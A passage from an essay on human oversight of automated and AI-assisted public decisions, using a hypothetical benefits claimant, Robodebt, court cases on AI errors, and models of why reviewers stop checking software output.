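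Huq would fill this gap with an older rule. In the 1976 *Tameside* case, a minister ordered a council to abandon its plans for grammar schools without finding out whether the council could select pupils in time. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the right legal question. Huq argues that when officials rely heavily on AI, these steps should include checking whether the system is suitable and reliable. An agency could make these checks even though its officer with 200 files could hardly do so herself.

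The duty to make inquiries is limited, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. Paul Craig, a specialist in administrative law, doubts that this standard is enough for AI and suggests stricter review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is enough, because information about a recommendation's reliability becomes central when an authority relies heavily on it. A legal challenge to an agency that had never measured its software's error rate would be a good test of who is right.

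### Do oversight rules protect people or the software?

Ben Green surveyed 41 oversight policies and found that people largely cannot do what the policies expect. He concludes that these policies legitimise risky tools. Under such a policy, an agency may use a risky tool on condition that a person oversees it. The agency meets this condition even though the person can't reliably spot the tool's errors. It can therefore adopt a tool that it might otherwise have had to reject, and can answer critics by pointing to the human overseer.

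Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the plan goes to the public for review and approval. This would move the main check from the officer to the decision to buy the software. Barot also accepts that human intervention can make results worse, but recommends giving people better tools and knowledge for judging the system's output.

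The Uber litigation is some evidence against Green's argument. Because the law required human involvement, drivers could challenge Uber's account of it, and the appeal court found the reviews inadequate. Without that rule, the court would have had no reason to examine what the staff in Kraków did. But the remedy was slow. Drivers complained to the French regulator in 2020, the fine came six years later, and Uber's appeal is still pending. Also, many people whom an agency wrongly refuses will never bring a case.

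Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept much of this criticism but blame vague drafting. They identify nine roles that a human in the loop may serve, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. Lawmakers should choose the role they want and then give the person what that role requires. An officer needs the medical file and time to read it if she is there to correct errors, but needs to speak to Dale if she is there so that Dale feels heard. She may also do one job well and fail at another, for example by listening patiently to Dale but accepting the software's misreading of the diary.

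Lawmakers could answer Green by testing whether oversight works. *Authority* is the easiest part to document, although a written power means little if managers penalise officers who use it. *Time* is harder to fake, because an officer who closes a 300-page file in two minutes hasn't read it. For *information*, the agency can check whether the officer opened the documents that the software left out.

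None of this shows that she notices mistakes, so the agency should also measure error detection, for instance by planting errors, as banks can do to test their analysts. If officers caught 40 of 50 realistic errors, their detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. The agency would also have to count how often they overrode correct recommendations, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error.

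No law discussed here sets a minimum detection rate, perhaps partly because the right level depends on the stakes and the software's accuracy. Lawmakers could avoid choosing a number by requiring agencies to publish their own test results. That would come close to Green's proposal, and it would put the burden on the agency rather than on Dale, who can't run the test.

### A human decision or a well-calibrated machine decision

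In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq (not Samiul Huq) disputes an assumption behind better oversight, that Dale is entitled to a human decision. He finds that none of four justifications supports a general right: that human decisions are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual, and that machine decisions harm third parties.

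He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The right would cover due process, privacy and discrimination as well as the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Dale's case shows the appeal of his proposal, because a right to two minutes of a busy officer's attention gives her neither a hearing nor much assurance of accuracy. She might do better with software that an independent body had tested thoroughly.

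Calibration, however, is a property of many decisions, not of any single one. If well-calibrated software gives 90% confidence for each of 100 refusals, about ten of those claimants are entitled to the benefit. The agency would have respected the statistical part of their right, but none of the ten could use the figures to show that their own refusal was wrong. Any court enforcing such a right would also have to choose between definitions of fairness that can't all hold at once, as with the risk scores for defendants.

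In Dale's claim, nobody can measure how often the software interprets "reliably" correctly until someone with authority has settled what the word means. A person can settle it, give reasons and hear Dale's objections. This is a stronger argument for having a person decide disputed meanings than for having a person check whether two dates match, which software may do better.

The law could combine the two rights by requiring tested software for the first decision and a proper human rehearing for anyone who asks. The UK safeguards already come close to this for automated decisions, although they set no accuracy standard. The weakness of this approach is that a rehearing helps only the people who ask for one. If the agency wrongly refused 1,000 claimants and 30% of them sought a rehearing, the other 700 would not benefit, and they might well include the people least able to write a letter.

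The agency could instead send every proposed refusal to an officer without waiting for a request. If 60 of the 200 daily recommendations were refusals, she would have seven and a half minutes for each, more than three times as long as before. But the other 140 claimants would get fully automated approvals based on their health data. Approving a benefit is also a significant decision, so the agency would need their explicit consent or a suitable legal basis to pay them without human review.

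## Who answers for a shared decision

Even an officer who sees every proposed refusal will sign some wrong ones. Suppose one of them is Ruth Dale's. The software's summary listed 20 walks of 200 metres but left out the 50 days on which she couldn't walk that far, and the officer signed after two minutes. The officer's manager had set a target of 200 files a day. The agency had bought the software without testing it on old claims, and the developer had trained it on years of over-strict decisions.

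Any of them might have prevented the refusal, but they could answer for it in different ways. Legal liability means owing compensation or a penalty. Professional discipline can mean losing a job or a licence. Public accountability means explaining the failure to a parliament, an auditor or voters, and fixing the system. Moral blame depends on what somebody knew and could reasonably have done.

| | What they controlled | Who could hold them to account | What moral blame depends on |
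|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Whether to open the diary | Her employer | Whether she had time to open it |
| Manager | Files per day | Senior staff and auditors | Whether he knew what officers were skipping |
| Agency | Buying, testing and using the software | Tribunals, courts and parliament | Whether it looked for errors and acted on complaints |
| Developer | Training data and stated limitations | The agency, under its contract, and regulators | Whether it knew of the weakness and disclosed it |

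Dale would probably get no damages from any of them. English law gives people no general right to damages for an unlawful administrative decision, so she would appeal and collect her arrears from the agency. The developer's contract is with the agency, not with her. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as a missing benefit. US law is less settled. According to Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026), a New York judge dismissed a suit by a lawyer who had filed a brief with AI errors, but declined to consider her state product liability claims against OpenAI, which left the developer's liability undecided.

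A rough calculation can separate the officer's part in the errors from her manager's. Suppose the software makes 20 wrong recommendations a day. A careful officer with enough time would catch 12 of them, and a careful officer with two minutes per file would catch four. This officer caught two. The errors that got through are then

(20 − 12) + (12 − 4) + (4 − 2) = 18

The first eight come from the software, and even good review would have missed them. The workload accounts for the next eight, and the officer's own carelessness for only two. Courts don't divide responsibility this way and can hold several parties fully liable for the same harm. But by this calculation, little would change if the agency simply replaced her with someone more careful.

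### The moral crumple zone

The agency may still be tempted to blame the officer, because her name is on the letter. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly hold a person responsible when she had limited control over an automated system. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

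Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, but managers had known about problems with the plant's filters for weeks without shutting down the reactor, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects to treating those actions as the whole explanation.

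Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its oversight of its drivers. The case fits Elish's idea only in part because the driver deserved some blame, but nobody who had designed her job was charged.

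Sometimes it is fair to blame the signer. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, a lawyer attributed invented legal authorities in a brief to generative AI. The court held him responsible for what he had submitted, regardless of how the errors got there. Mealey's *Arizona Attorney Hit With Formal Reprimand For AI Errors* (2026) reports that another federal judge reprimanded a lawyer over four filings because even unintentional errors showed negligence.

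A lawyer can generally decide whether to use the tool, look up each case before filing and ask for more time. Dale's officer didn't choose the software and couldn't have read 200 medical files in a day. Three questions therefore help identify a crumple zone: could the person have found the error, could she have acted on it, and did she have any real say over her working conditions?

Someone who did not make an error directly can still be responsible for it. When two federal judges withdrew opinions in 2025, an intern and a clerk had used the AI, but the judges ran the chambers and signed the opinions. Similarly, the manager at Dale's agency never saw her file but decided how long anyone could spend on it.

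The philosopher Pim Haselager also worries about scapegoating. In CBA National's *Keeping humans in the loop*, he argues that organisations should settle people's right to refuse AI advice before introducing it into legal decisions. That right would help an officer who wants to depart from a recommendation, but an officer who never opens the diary would have no reason to use it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a different accountability problem, because most cases had no human reviewer to blame. The scheme was meant to recover benefits overpaid since 2010–11. Its software compared the income recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office, which it spread evenly over the year. This "income averaging" produced false debts because entitlement depended on what people earned each fortnight.

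Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing.

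Robodebt's software matched records and did simple arithmetic, which did not require AI in the modern sense. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* points out that using algorithms was not new, and that Robodebt differed in lacking human oversight. The case is therefore good evidence about automation and the officials who run it, but weak evidence about how well people work with language models. A much more capable program would have produced the same debts if officials had set it to average incomes.

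According to Mortgage Business, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, presumably using a wider definition. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) reports that one victim, Felicity de Somerville, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning.

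People challenged their debts, often successfully. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to many first-tier tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging. But each decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could accept the loss and keep averaging everyone else's income. It stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, around the time the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful.

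The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. About A$112 million was compensation, which would come to less than A$300 each for the 381,000 people who had paid. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Holding individuals to account took longer. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, a sealed chapter recommended investigations by the police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission and several disciplinary bodies.

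The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, partly because it could not impose sanctions (Curtis, *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*). It later investigated them, and in March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), one former official intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017, and the other misled staff at another department during work on a 2015 cabinet submission.

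Those findings concern deception, which is much easier to blame on one person than a bad rule that many people approved. The commission cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission attributed his failure to notice misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. It also ruled out referring anyone for criminal charges.

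The state paid and two officials lost their reputations, but the people who kept the rule going faced few personal consequences. Front-line staff did not become a moral crumple zone either, although the Royal Commission examined how administering the scheme affected them. Responsibility moved up the hierarchy and then spread out, because each senior figure could point to somebody else's advice. The Royal Commission's 57 recommendations included stronger ways to discipline former agency heads, according to the Goulburn Post. This addresses a problem that human sign-off alone wouldn't solve, since senior officials can leave before anyone establishes what went wrong.

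### Can a litigant sue the judge?

If a tribunal judge had copied the software's mistake into her ruling, Dale might want to sue her. A federal court in Nevada considered a similar suit in August 2026, in *Phillips v. Parlade*. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, alleged that a state judge, Mari Parlade, had relied entirely on AI to rule on motions in his divorce. He argued that she therefore hadn't performed a judicial act and couldn't claim judicial immunity, the rule that protects judges from lawsuits over their rulings.

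Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case. Her order, which Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) quotes at length, applies immunity even to rulings made in error or with malice. The two exceptions are non-judicial acts and acts in "clear absence of all jurisdiction". To decide whether an act is judicial, courts consider whether it is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Navarro reasoned that issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function. The test depends on the kind of act, not on how much thought went into it.

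Nobody established that Parlade used AI. Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that Parlade had denied five motions for lacking a required heading. Phillips had included the heading, but not in capital letters, and inferred that only software would have missed it. A tired human could have missed it too. Phillips's history of lawsuits also made him an unpromising plaintiff. In *Phillips v. Parlade* (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, 2025), a magistrate judge counted the case as at least his tenth federal suit over alleged misconduct connected with state courts.

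The ruling comes from a trial court and doesn't bind other courts, and Phillips cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction. But the result fits with *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), in which the US Supreme Court upheld immunity for a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. If immunity covers a ruling made with so little inquiry, using software probably wouldn't remove it.

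Judicial immunity has limits. Reason's *Michigan judge can be sued for livestreaming a mock hearing* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court let a suit proceed against a judge who staged a hearing for a teenager who had fallen asleep on a field trip. Unlike a mock hearing, an AI-written ruling decides a case.

The usual remedy for judicial error is an appeal. If losing parties could sue judges, judges would have a reason to favour whoever was most likely to sue, and each lawsuit could lead to another against the judge who decided it. An appeal can also correct the order itself, which damages would leave in force, and the higher court's ruling can guide later cases. For example, ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that a Georgia appeal court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law.

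Appeal is a weaker remedy when the complaint is that the judge didn't think, because the judgment seldom shows this. A successful appeal also wouldn't compensate Dale for the stress of ten months without income. A state could pay this compensation from public funds without making judges personally liable. Disciplinary proceedings remain possible, and can cover how a judge worked as well as what the judge ordered.

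### What Dale needs in order to challenge the refusal

To appeal effectively, Dale first needs to be told that software contributed to the decision. If the letter mentions only an officer, she may spend her appeal disputing the assessor's account of the car park, when the problem is a summary she doesn't know exists.

She also needs the software's output, including that summary, because a general description of the program wouldn't help her much. When she sees "20 walks of 200 metres" but no mention of the 50 days when she couldn't walk that far, she can spot the mistake in seconds without knowing anything about machine learning.

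Dale needs the officer's own reasons to know which findings to contest. If the officer accepted the summary, Dale should send the full diary. If the officer read the diary but thinks "reliably" means two days a week, more medical evidence won't help, and Dale should argue about what the rule means.

Finally, the claimant needs a fresh review by somebody with the power to replace the decision. A reviewer who uses the same tool can easily repeat the error. Suppose 100 wrongly refused claimants appeal, and in 60 of their cases the software's summary omits the decisive evidence. A reviewer who reads only the summaries can't correct any of those 60. If she corrects half of the other 40, 20 claimants win. A reviewer who reads the original files and corrects half of all the errors would correct 50. The first reviewer may be just as conscientious, but the 80 wrong refusals she upheld would make the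 software look more accurate than it is.

The review should therefore start from the original documents and anything new that Dale sends, and the reviewer should record her own conclusion before seeing the software's output. When she finds an error that probably affects other people, somebody has to search for their cases too. The tribunals that rejected income averaging gave individual claimants a fresh decision but had no way to correct the rule itself.

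### Do people think AI-assisted decisions are fair?

In February 2026 a US appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in his work. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes the court's warning that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing their judgement. The court offered no evidence of what the public thinks, but researchers have gathered some evidence on this.

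Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than similar proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. An AI judge that did both seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither. The preference for humans appeared to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that only a person could listen.

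Those experiments compared human judges with AI judges, but most courts are considering AI that assists judges. *Algorithms in the Court* (2023), an exploratory survey by Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel, covered different stages of a judge's work. Respondents generally saw algorithms as fairer for gathering information than for analysing it, choosing a decision or carrying it out. Several courts have set roughly the same limit on AI use.

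People judging a short description may also react differently from someone who has just lost a benefit. Perceived fairness does not measure accuracy. An agency could raise its fairness ratings by letting Dale speak to a sympathetic officer who has no power to change the result, which would be worse than honestly telling him by letter that software had made the decision.

### Why people stop checking

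Any review depends on people continuing to check, and several pressures work against this, the simplest being time. An officer who spends ten minutes on the diary falls behind her target that day. If she skips it, any error she missed may surface months later in another department, and she may not be told.

People also rely on each other's checks. Suppose an officer, a team leader and an appeal reviewer would each catch 60% of errors if they worked carefully. If their misses are unrelated, only 6.4% of errors (0.4³) get past all three. But if each assumes the others are careful, checks less closely and catches only 20%, about 51% (0.8³) get past them, more than the 40% that one careful person would miss alone.

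*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to explain how this can become normal. In its model, users can argue with the AI's output, develop an answer together with the AI, audit its output before using it, vary their effort with the stakes, or accept its output by default. They switch between these strategies depending on how much they trust the AI, how noticeable its errors are and how much work checking takes. Users who mainly want to produce a lot tend to end up accepting by default.

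Between users, the model becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone would be better off if nobody did. Suppose, for example, that checking takes an officer 3 units of effort and saves her and one colleague 2 units of trouble each, because they share the complaints.

| | Colleague checks | Colleague doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Officer checks | 1 | −1 |
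| Officer doesn't check | 2 | 0 |

The table gives the officer's payoff. She and her colleague each do better by not checking, whatever the other does, so both get 0, though they would each get 1 if both checked. Hila calls the large-scale version "delegation lock-in", in which careful users also start accepting outputs by default because they can't compete with faster colleagues.

The paper expresses the value of joining the majority as

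U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

where n is the level of adoption, P the quality of the results, C the effort required and r the benefit of working the same way as others. Suppose C is 0.5, r is 1 and n runs from 0 to 1. If quality falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as everyone adopts the practice, each user's payoff still rises from 1.8 to 2.2. People would have no individual reason to stop, even though the work had become a third worse.

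The main result of Hila's theory depends heavily on its assumptions. Hila assumes the order of payoffs that creates the dilemma, and also that heavy use eventually lowers quality, partly by eroding people's ability to evaluate the output. The paper doesn't measure either. When the software is very accurate, checking isn't always worthwhile, so some delegation is a sensible use of time.

The model is still useful for thinking about remedies. Hila expects groups to check more when they openly discuss their standards, or when institutions change the payoffs through audits, disclosure rules and penalties. In the example above, an officer who skips the check saves 1 unit, so a penalty of 10 would deter her if the agency detected more than one skipped check in ten. But this works only if she has time to check, and penalizing officers who have 200 files a day would recreate the moral crumple zone.

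The evidence that people lose skill is stronger in medicine than in law. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed, and the centres were also doing many more examinations, which may have tired the doctors. It also covers a visual task, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for judges or benefits officers, although Haselager predicted in 2019 that predictive software could weaken lawyers' legal and moral judgement.

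New staff may be at greater risk than experienced ones, since an officer who has only ever corrected drafts may never learn to decide a claim from a medical file. Blaming her for missing the diary would then be unfair even if she had plenty of time. Her agency could have her decide five claims a week without the software, which at 15 minutes each would take 75 minutes, or about 3% of her working week.
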